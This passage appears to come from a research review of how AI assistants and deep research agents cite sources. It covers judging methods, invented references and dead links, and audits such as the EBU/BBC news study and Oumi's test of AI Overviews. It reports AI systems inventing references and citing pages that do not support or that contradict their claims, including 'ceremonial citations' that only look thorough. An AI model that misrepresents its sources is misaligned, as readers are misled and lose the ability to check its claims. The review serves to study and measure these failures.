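*CiteEval* argues that support is too narrow a standard for a good citation. A science-fiction film script may support a sentence about inertia, but a physics book would be a better source if the system had also retrieved one. Xu and colleagues had people rate citations from 1 to 5, taking credibility and redundancy into account. For individual sentences, ALCE-style recall had a correlation of 0.41 with these ratings, and the researchers' own method had a correlation of 0.73. Part of this gap is expected, because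 ALCE-style recall uses an entailment classifier, which is not designed to assess credibility.

Even small differences in an automatic judge's strictness matter when most citations are good. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, tested five such judges against human verdicts on scientific claims. The most lenient judge accepted 90% of the supported claims and caught 54% of the unsupported ones, while GPT-4o accepted 46% and caught 92%. At these rates, if 10 citations in 100 were unsupported, the lenient judge would flag about 14 citations and GPT-4o about 58. In both cases, most of the flagged citations would actually be supported.

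The gap was smaller on answers from working research systems, but the judges' estimates of the share of unsupported citations in the same text still ranged from about 3% to 18%. They also disagreed about which citations were unsupported, and one judge accepted between 60% and 80% of the citations that another rejected. A support rate therefore means little unless the study names its judge and shows how that judge compares with human raters.

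Goo and colleagues suggest using human verdicts to set the point at which a judge raises an alarm. The judge scores n citations that people have found unsupported, with higher scores for those that look better supported. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position k as the threshold:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the share of unsupported citations that the developer is willing to miss, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labelled citations and α = 0.1, k is 90, and the system flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th labelled one. On average, this catches at least 90% of unsupported citations if the new ones resemble the labelled ones. When the researchers set the threshold with easy cases, it caught only 37% of harder ones.

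### Four choices that move the score

Two careful teams using the same judge can report different figures for the same answers, because the definition of support leaves several questions open and the teams may settle them differently.

Studies differ in how much text they take a citation mark to cover. Liu and colleagues counted a mark only for the sentence that contains it, though they acknowledged that its scope is often ambiguous. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues let a mark at the end of a passage cover all the uncited sentences before it, because models often use one reference for several related claims. Suppose three sentences about a lighthouse end with a single mark, which links to a leaflet that supports only the last sentence. Under the narrow rule, coverage is 33% and the only citation is a good one. Under the broad rule, coverage is 100%, but two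 of the three pairs of sentence and source fail. If the leaflet supported all three sentences, recall would be 33% under the narrow rule and 100% under the broad one.

How partial support is counted can change the figure just as much. In the five-sentence answer, precision is 67% under Liu and colleagues' rule. It falls to 33% if only marks that fully support a sentence on their own count, and rises to 83% if every partially supporting mark counts, including the one that only names Thomas Hale. Onweller and colleagues score a claim 0 if any uncertainty remains. Yeginbergen and colleagues' judge used a five-point scale, and they treated 1 and 2 as no support, 3 as partial and 4 and 5 as full, so a one-point difference in the judge's score can change the category.

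How much of the page the judge sees matters because the evidence is often far down. If the lighthouse appears in the county history only after several thousand words on the harbour, a judge given just the opening will find no support for 1871. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters when checking whether the pages were on topic. Goo and colleagues instead moved a window across the whole cited passage, and warn that keeping only its beginning makes the share of unsupported citations look several times higher.

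Finally, evaluators cannot open some cited pages. Suppose that 60 of 100 citations support their sentences, 20 do not, and 20 lead to pages that the software cannot retrieve. The support rate is 60% if the missing pages count as failures and 75% if they are left out, and the true figure could be anything from 60% to 80%. *CompareDR* (2026), a method for comparing research reports, labels such cases "insufficient material" rather than counting them as contradictions. Recognising them takes care, because some websites block automated visitors and others return a normal success code for a page that no longer exists. *ScholarEval* (2025) counted a link as invalid only when the server returned a clear error, so it presented its count of bad links as a minimum.

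## References that do not exist and links that do not open

Some citations point to sources that don't exist, so a reader can't check whether they support the sentence. A model might cite a book about Carrow Point that nobody wrote, or link to a page that the county history website never had. Links to real pages can also fail because the website has removed the page, moved it or limited it to paying visitors. A reader who lands on an error page usually can't tell which of these has happened.

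### How a model invents a reference

A reference gives the authors, title, journal or conference, and year in a fixed form. A model that has learned this form can fill each slot with something plausible for the subject, even if the pieces never belonged together. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The paper cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. The reference looks normal, but the researchers searched the main databases and found no such article. Web addresses also follow patterns. Many news sites build them from a section name and the words of the headline, so a model can write a convincing address for an article without having seen the real one.

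Models do best with famous works, which appear often in their training data. Xu and colleagues repeatedly asked 13 models for references on the same subjects and measured how often each model repeated itself:

stability = 1 − (number of different titles / total number of references)

The score is 0 if no title recurs. Real references from DeepSeek, the most accurate model, scored 0.58 on average, and its invented ones scored 0.23. Well-known papers recurred often, while invented titles tended to change from run to run. The share of invalid references also rose with the publication year the models gave, from 28% for works dated 2000 to 99% for works dated 2025. This is probably because the training data contained very few of the newest papers.

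*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early count in which GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. Many of the false references paired real authors with made-up titles, so readers who recognised an author's name could not assume that the paper existed.

Retrieval puts real addresses in the model's input, so the model should not need to invent them. But it can still get an address wrong if it writes the address out itself instead of leaving that to software, and a model with access to search may answer without using it. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes a test by *Wired* in which some AI platforms gave wildly inaccurate answers about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

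### Telling the failures apart

A checker needs different evidence for each kind of failure:

| Problem | What a check finds |
|---|---|
| Invented address | The page does not open, and no web archive has a copy |
| Dead link | The page does not open, but an archive has an old copy |
| Blocked page | The site refuses the checking program, but a browser reaches the page or a paywall |
| Link to a copy | The page opens, but it republishes an article from another site |
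| Invented reference | No database or web search finds the work |
| Garbled reference | A search finds a real work with a different title, author or year |

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) automated the first two rows in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Their program requests the page and, if that fails, looks for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. A saved copy shows that the address once worked. If there is no saved copy either, they count the address as hallucinated. They describe the resulting rates as lower bounds, but the archive is incomplete, so a real page that disappeared before anyone saved it also counts as hallucinated, which pushes the rate up.

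Blocked pages can distort the count much more. Academic publishers often refuse automated visitors, so Rao and colleagues did not count an explicit refusal as a failure. They also opened, in a real browser, 600 addresses that had given unclear results. Of these, 89% belonged to working sites, though most showed a paywall or other barrier, and 11% were dead.

For references without an address, Xu and colleagues' program searches a computer science index, Google Scholar and the wider web for the title. It then scores how similar the cited title is to the closest match, based on how many characters would have to change to turn one into the other. A reference counts as valid if it scores above 0.9. In real papers, 0.4% of references scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of references written by models. The program checks only the title, so a reference with a real title and the wrong authors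 passes.

Such garbled references are common enough that *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats them as a separate failure from fully invented ones. Fortune (2026) reported both kinds in at least 53 NeurIPS papers. Some references had an invented title and author. Others were based on real papers but expanded an author's initials into a guessed first name, or added and dropped coauthors.

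### Addresses from systems with search

Every system in Rao and colleagues' April 2026 study had web search. The researchers took existing answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English from eight models and two deep research agents, which together cited about 23,000 addresses. Six of the ten systems show the range:

| System | Addresses | Did not open | No archived copy | Archived copy exists |
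|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Together, the two deep research agents apparently invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for the eight other models. Google's agent accounts for the difference, since it supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight other models. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, and that an agent working through many steps may blend parts of real addresses into false ones. They could not inspect either system to check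 this.

The last column suggests where the dead links come from. None of the dead links from four OpenAI models, including the two in the table, had ever been archived, as one would expect if the models had written the addresses from memory. About 60% of the Claude models' dead links had once worked, which suggests that they came from real but outdated search results.

In a second part of the study, newer models answered expert questions from 32 fields, and 8.2% of 168,021 addresses did not open. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and reached 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on healthcare. The researchers collected these addresses from the search results behind the answers, not from the models' text, so the figures reflect dead pages in search results more than invented addresses. Conventional search also returns dead pages. Ahrefs, a search marketing company whose count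 appears in beSpacific's *New Study*, found that 2.38% of the addresses ChatGPT cited led to a "not found" page, compared with 0.84% for Google Search.

An earlier test of news links had much worse results. In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original among the first three results. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published that March, the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%.

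Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited addresses that led to error pages, and more than half of Gemini's answers had invented or broken links. The test did not separate invented addresses from dead ones. Some links worked but led to republished copies instead of the original articles. Perplexity Pro cited such copies for three of ten *Texas Tribune* articles, although Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. A copy may let the reader check the claim, but it deprives the original publisher of credit and visitors.

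The Tow Center asked each tool about each excerpt only once, and the tools have changed since. Stanford HAI described a February 2026 audit of six chatbots, many of which correctly answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions about same-day news. That audit did not repeat the Tow Center's test, and an accurate answer can still include a broken link.

### References from models without working search

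Xu and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark mostly measured what models produce from memory. They asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science, and their program checked about 332,000 of them. Half were invalid. The share of invalid references was 14% for DeepSeek, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5, 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. It also depended heavily on the field. DeepSeek's share was 3% in computer vision and 53% in the catch-all category "other computer science".

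In half of the runs, the researchers turned on web search and step-by-step reasoning through a third-party service. The average rate was 53% without these settings and 55% with them, but GPT-5's rose from 43% to 59%. Xu and colleagues caution that the settings may not have activated the companies' own search tools, so this result is weak evidence of how search affects the rate.

These rates are far above the 3% to 13% that Rao and colleagues found. Access to working search probably explains much of the gap, but the studies also set different tasks. Xu and colleagues counted titles, not addresses, and their prompt required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and did not allow an empty answer. A model that could recall only six real papers had to invent the rest or break the instructions. An ordinary question puts a chatbot under less pressure to invent references.

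### How invented references reach print

Xu and colleagues also ran their program on 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025. It flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references, and 16 assistants spent about a month checking the flagged ones by hand. They confirmed 739 as invalid, of which 603 were untraceable and 136 had serious errors in their details. Only about one reference in 3,000 was confirmed invalid, but these were spread over 604 papers, or 1.07% of those examined.

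The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. The rise coincided with the spread of AI writing tools, but that doesn't prove they caused it, and the earlier figures show that people already made such mistakes without chatbots. One wrong title for a paper on a method called AugMix appeared in 16 papers. The researchers traced it to a button on the reviewing website OpenReview that generated the faulty reference.

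A survey of researchers helps explain why errors in references go uncorrected. Of 94 respondents, 41.5% admitted pasting in reference data without checking it. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 17.3% had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7% did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. The sample is small, and the real habits may be worse because people tend to overstate their diligence in surveys.

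The consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* in October 2025, with 45 references. *Chasing the Hallucinations*, a June 2026 audit by GPTZero, which sells reference-checking software, found that only five pointed accurately to real sources, 28 were garbled versions of real sources, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero judged that only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, while 11 of the garbled ones did. KPMG's claim that a Japanese railway used AI agents rested on a 2019 press release that does not mention AI.

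KPMG withdrew the report after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the *Financial Times* that it misdescribed their use of AI (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*). A KPMG spokesperson told Going Concern, an accounting news site, that the firm expects its staff to validate content and verify sources. GPTZero blames an AI research tool for the errors, but *Incident 1563* (AI Incident Database, 2026) lists the system and the extent of its involvement as unconfirmed. Individuals can also face consequences, as in the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, where a court sanctioned a New York lawyer for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

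### What software can catch

Asking a model whether a reference looks real is a poor way to check it. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and the models classified 38% correctly on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best model, Baidu's ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting 94 of the 100. An average this far below chance suggests that the examples were unusually misleading, but it gives no reason to trust a model's unaided opinion.

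Models gave far fewer broken links when they could check whether the links opened. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool called urlhealth, which reports whether an address opens and, if the page is missing, whether an archived copy exists. The models answered 435 questions, checked their own links and replaced bad ones. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the paper's separate count of every address the models proposed, 2.4% of GPT-5.1's were invented or dead.

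The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because of blocked pages and paywalls. If these resembled the 600 that the researchers opened in a browser, one or two more addresses in every hundred would be dead. The model also has to act on the tool's results. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the model's final links still did not work.

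A link check can also miss an invented reference that has a real identifier. Rao and colleagues describe an early case in which ChatGPT made up five medical articles and gave them numbers from the PubMed database that belonged to unrelated papers. To catch this, a program would also have to compare the titles.

Whether a source exists is the easiest thing about a citation to check automatically, because the answer is yes or no and doesn't depend on what the sentence means. The urlhealth tool is 83 lines of code and uses no language model. It doesn't need to read the page, so it can often confirm that an address once worked even when the article is behind a paywall. Checking whether the source supports the sentence requires the article's text and a judgement about what it says, and automatic judges often give conflicting results.

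## Real pages that do not support the sentence

A cited page can load and cover the right subject without supporting the sentence that cites it. Software that only tests links will miss this, and a reader will notice only by looking for the relevant passage on the page. Audits find this fault much more often than invented addresses or dead links.

### Forms of the fault

The simplest case is a sentence with a detail that the cited page lacks. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, contains many examples. Journalists at public broadcasters checked how AI assistants answered questions about the news. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports, many of the figures in the answer appeared in neither of its two sources. The journalist could not tell whether ChatGPT had found them elsewhere or made them up.

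A sentence can also make a stronger claim than its page does. Copilot told Czech Radio, as a fact, that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". The cited page was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra, so it showed only that he held this opinion. In a more extreme case, Perplexity found nothing on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and so answered that, according to the site, he had not given one.

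Some sentences combine facts from two pages into a claim that appears on neither page. Suppose the county history website reports that a storm damaged the Carrow Point lighthouse in 1933, and the lighthouse society's page dates the electric light to 1934. If the model writes "The lighthouse changed to electric light because of storm damage", it has added the cause itself. Saying that the lamp burned oil for 63 years is different, because that follows from the dates on the two pages. In a real case, Copilot combined Musk's resignation as an adviser to President Trump with the argument about the salute, and misleadingly implied that the salute had caused the resignation.

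A citation mark can also follow the wrong sentence. If the mark for the county history follows "The tower is 42 metres high" instead of "The lighthouse opened in 1871", the reader looks for a height on a page that gives only a date. This can happen even when both statements have good sources. Gemini made a similar error when it credited a claim about the Los Angeles fires to CBC News but linked to an NPR page.

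The page may even contradict the sentence. ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while the appeal was still under way. Direct quotes can also be inaccurate. Of the 1,053 answers in the study that contained a direct quote, 12% had a significant problem with the quote's accuracy. Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying that members could not "withstand drastic pay reductions", but the wording in the cited article was "can't afford to have savage pay cuts".

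### Fourteen models writing research reports

Onweller and colleagues, researchers at the accounting firm PwC, measured how often this happens in long reports. They gave 14 models a web search tool and research questions from a pool of 130, and told them to do at least a set amount of searching and to cite in a set format. A program then paired each sentence with its citations, fetched the cited pages, and tested whether each link worked. They used a model to judge whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts.

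| Model | Runs that produced a cited report | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 100% | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 52% |
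| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 80% of the pages were also on topic, but the share that supported the sentences citing them ranged from 39% to 77%. Among the three open models, that share fell as low as 24%. The contrast was clearest for GPT-5.4, which had only one failed link in 2,159 checks, but whose cited pages did not support more than half of its sentences.

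Newer models did not reliably score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, though Claude Sonnet improved by seven points between versions. OpenAI's models tended to cite more and score lower than Anthropic's. Onweller and colleagues suspect that a model drawing on many passages is more likely to mix them up.

The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call "factual accuracy", measures whether the cited page supports the statement, so a true statement fails if the page doesn't contain it. Statements also fail when the judge is uncertain, which lowers the scores. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people.

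The rule that a citation also covers the uncited sentences before it probably lowers the scores further. A model loses points when it leaves its own commentary uncited and then cites a fact, so some of the difference between models' scores may come from where they place their citations.

The test may also have used fewer questions than the pool of 130 suggests. The rates in the first column, such as 83.3% and 96.7% before rounding, are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which would fit 30 questions per model. If so, Pixtral Large's scores come from five reports. These problems are far too small to explain the gap between working links and supported sentences, but small differences in rank between models mean little.

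The same gap had already appeared in medicine, where SourceCheckup, a 2025 evaluation, tested whether the sources that models cited supported their statements. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, reports its finding that valid links did not ensure fully supported answers, even when the model had retrieved documents to work from. Patients may struggle to find such errors because many lack the subject knowledge or access to medical databases needed to check.

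### What happens as an agent searches more

Onweller and colleagues limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls (individual uses of a tool such as web search). For both models, the share of supported sentences fell as the limit rose, even though more searching gives a model more pages to choose from.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
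| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

GPT-5.4 lost 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22. The paper's headline drop of "approximately 42%" is the average of these two numbers, so it is also in percentage points. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between 2 and 10 calls. Its results changed little from 30 to 100 calls, then fell again at 150. At every level, over 92% of links worked and over 92% of pages were on topic, so the agents kept finding suitable pages but reported their content less accurately.

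Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. With more pages in its input, a model has more chances to attach a figure from one page to a claim from another. Other research suggests ways this could happen. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) reports that a test called DeepHalluBench showed agents favour evidence they meet early or repeatedly. Such an agent could base a claim on an early page and then cite a later one that differs slightly. Information can also degrade when one agent passes notes to another. Hirsch and colleagues tried two remedies for this, which raised citation precision by 3 to 7 percentage points.

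Report length is another possible explanation. An agent that searches more will probably write more, and a longer report may have more uncited sentences before each citation. Under Onweller and colleagues' rule, each of those sentences can count as a failure. Their test doesn't separate this effect from overload. Comparing reports of equal length would help, as would counting only the sentence directly before each citation.

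The paper does not give the number of citations behind each figure, and some of the numbers could be very small. GPT-5.4's first score, 78.6% before rounding, could be 11 citations out of 14, and Claude's 80.0% could be four out of five. GPT-5.4's fall is so steep that chance is an unlikely explanation, but chance is harder to rule out for Claude's. The results of the study's two tests also don't fully agree. In the main test, the leading models made between 73 and 211 calls, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, which is higher than its score at any limit of 10 or more calls in the second test.

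### A mark on one page, support on another

Onweller and colleagues compared each sentence only with the pages cited for it. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, compared each one with every page that the system listed, which shows whether a badly cited sentence had support somewhere else. They recorded the results in two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each page. In the first grid, C, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the page. In the second, F, it is 1 if the page supports the statement. Two of their measures are:

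citation accuracy = Σ(C × F) / ΣC

citation thoroughness = Σ(C × F) / ΣF

The product C × F is 1 only where a statement cites a page that supports it. Accuracy is therefore the share of citations that are right, and thoroughness is the share of all possible right citations that the answer includes. In the following example, based on three statements about Carrow Point, the county history doesn't mention electric light:

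| Statement | County history | Lighthouse society | Tourist leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse opened in 1871. | Cited, supports | Not cited, supports | Neither |
| It changed to electric light in 1934. | Cited, no support | Not cited, supports | Neither |
| The tower is 42 metres high. | Neither | Neither | Cited, supports |

Two of the three citations are right, so accuracy is 67%. A page supports a statement in four cases, and the answer cites two of them, so thoroughness is 50%. No statement counts as unsupported, because at least one listed page supports each. The second statement cites the wrong page, and citing the lighthouse society's page instead would fix this without changing the text.

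The researchers put 303 questions to nine public search and research tools in August 2025. Of these, 168 were on debated issues, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. A model judge, GPT-5 by default, made about 80,000 comparisons between statements and pages. These are the results for five research modes and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search:

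| System | Citations per statement | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements with no support on any listed page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 1.4 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 0.8 | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 0.3 | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 0.2 | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 0.2 | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 0.4 | 31.4% | 58.9% |

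A system can have fairly accurate citations and still leave most of what it writes unsupported. YouChat's citations were accurate 72% of the time, but three-quarters of its relevant statements had no support on any page it listed. A reader who checked a few of YouChat's citations would overestimate how well the whole report was supported.

The two GPT-5 rows also complicate the finding on search depth, because they show that more material doesn't inevitably lead to worse citations. Deep research mode listed 18 sources on average, against 14 for ordinary search, and wrote about four times as many statements, yet its citations were right far more often. The modes may differ in how OpenAI trained or instructed them, so the comparison can't show how more searching would affect either one.

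Some of the numbers should be treated with caution. The judge's verdicts correlated with human verdicts at only 0.62 on 100 comparisons, and the researchers left out the roughly 15% of pages their software could not read. The paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile. In the table, its reports averaged about six citations, three or four of them correct, and about seven relevant statements, almost none of them supported. For both to be true, nearly all the correct citations would have to be on statements that the judge had classed as irrelevant to the question.

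### Answers about the news

In the study by the EBU and BBC, people rated the answers instead of a model. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers. According to DW (2025), the German international broadcaster that took part, the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer.

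Significant sourcing problems affected 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described many of the references as "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look thoroughly researched but don't support its claims.

Besides answers with unsupported sentences, the 31% includes answers with no links and answers that named a source too vaguely for anyone to check. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made wrong or uncheckable statements about its sources, such as "according to CBC News" above a list with nothing from CBC. The questions may have encouraged this, because each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without finding its articles.

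The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37% on the BBC's own questions. Copilot's rate of sourcing problems dropped from 27% to 10%, while Gemini's stayed at about 47%. The samples were modest, with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The BBC also switched from paid to free versions of some assistants between rounds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of newer models.

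The broadcasters judged how the assistants treated their own journalism, and the EBU campaigns for stricter rules on AI companies. Journalists may be stricter than ordinary readers, but they are also well placed to notice when a report has been distorted. The share of answers with significant sourcing problems ranged from 14% at one broadcaster to 51% at another. Differences in language and in strictness may each explain some of that range.

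After the study came out, the EBU looked for ways to repeat it on a rolling basis, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still relied on the October 2025 figures. Those figures describe assistants from mid-2025, and assistants improved between the BBC's two rounds, so the rates may have changed since.

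### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are short generated answers that Google places with its search results. At the request of the New York Times, the AI company Oumi tested them with SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. It ran the test in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote the overviews, and again in February 2026, after a change to Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. Among the correct answers, the share that their links did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

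Oumi's own account differs in the details. In *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, Webb (2026) reports that the 37% and 56% come from 158 questions for which the company had usable data from both rounds, and that they are shares of all the answers to those questions, not just the correct ones. Among correct answers only, the shares are about 42% and 60%, so the rise is almost as large. Accuracy on the same questions rose from 89% to 94%.

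In the largest sample for Gemini 3, which had 1,609 questions, the overview was correct and fully supported for 39% of questions, correct with at least one unsupported claim for 52%, and wrong for 9%. Oumi counted an overview as correct if it answered the question, but as fully supported only if the sources backed every claim in it. An overview in the 52% could therefore give a museum's opening year with a good source but add an unsupported remark about its visitors. The sources supported 67% of the 4,876 separate claims.

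Google sometimes found the right page but misread it. When asked about the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it found a website that listed the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, then stated that there was no record of his induction. When asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found a suitable tourism site but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

Oumi's method may exaggerate the problem. Google's links often point to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi kept only questions where every link did so and its software could find the passage. The judge then compared the claims with those passages, so it could reject a claim that had support elsewhere on the same page. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have used other text from the page, or sources that the overview doesn't list. Oumi checked its judge by hand on 25 correct overviews and reports few errors, but that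 is a small sample for a study of this size.

Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells tools for building AI models and used its own model, HallOumi++, to decide which claims had support. Webb's article tells readers that they can build similar models on Oumi's platform and offers them free credits. Oumi had not released HallOumi++ when the article appeared, so outsiders could not repeat the test with the same model.

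A Google spokesperson, Ned Adriance, told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. Mistakes in the answer key could distort the accuracy figures, but they don't affect whether a page supports a claim. Webb adds that Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on SimpleQA and on the corrected version that Google prefers. The objection about what people search for is stronger, because SimpleQA uses questions that at least one model had answered wrongly, so the rates for ordinary searches could be better.

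### Why the figures differ so much

The share of supported citations ranged from 17% to 80% in the two audits that scored citations individually. The figures are higher in some other studies. For example, Goo and colleagues' judges found support for at least 82% of the citations from working research systems. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies counted different things.

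| Study | Material | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Research reports from 11 leading models | Pairs of sentence and page with support | 39–77% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Answers to debate and expert questions | Citations whose page supports the statement | 31–79% |
| EBU and BBC | Answers about the news | Answers without a significant sourcing problem | 69% |
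| Webb | Short answers to factual questions | Claims with support | 67% |
| Webb | The same answers | Answers that are correct and fully supported | 39% |

The last two rows describe the same overviews. An answer is fully supported only if all its claims are, so the rate for whole answers is usually lower than the rate for claims. If each claim has a probability p of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with n claims is fully supported with probability

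pⁿ

If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported by its cited page, an answer with three claims has a 73% chance of having every claim supported, and one with 20 claims has a 12% chance. Real errors tend to cluster, so these numbers are only a guide, but almost any long report will contain some unsupported sentences even if most are supported.

Whether a cited page supports the sentence also depends on the task. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes looking up a scarce fact from writing a research report, where the main difficulty is reconciling many sources and organising them into a consistent account. A sentence that repeats one fact from one page is easy to support, but one that compares several pages may make a claim that none of them supports on its own. Such a comparison is also harder for a judge to assess.

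Models score very differently even when the task and scoring method are the same. In Onweller and colleagues' test, the best and worst of the 11 leading models were 38 points apart. A figure for "AI citations" in general therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers chose, and the figure for one product can change when its developer replaces the underlying model.

Scoring can also reward a system for citing little. A report with three accurate citations and 50 uncited claims can score 100% on citation accuracy. DeepResearch Bench, a widely used set of 100 PhD-level research tasks, guards against this by counting citations as well as measuring their accuracy. It scores report quality separately. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that another benchmark, ReportBench, compares cited statements with their sources and checks uncited statements against the web. Onweller and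 colleagues drew some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench but used their own rules for pairing sentences with pages, so a system's scores on the two tests are not directly comparable.

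## Sources that are cited but were not used to produce the answer

A model can write a sentence from memory and cite a page that supports it. A reader who compares the sentence with the page can't tell that the model didn't use the page to write it. To find out what a model used, researchers alter its input, examine its internal computation or ask it.

### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, set three conditions for a faithful citation:

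- The cited document is one that the system retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document causally influenced the statement.

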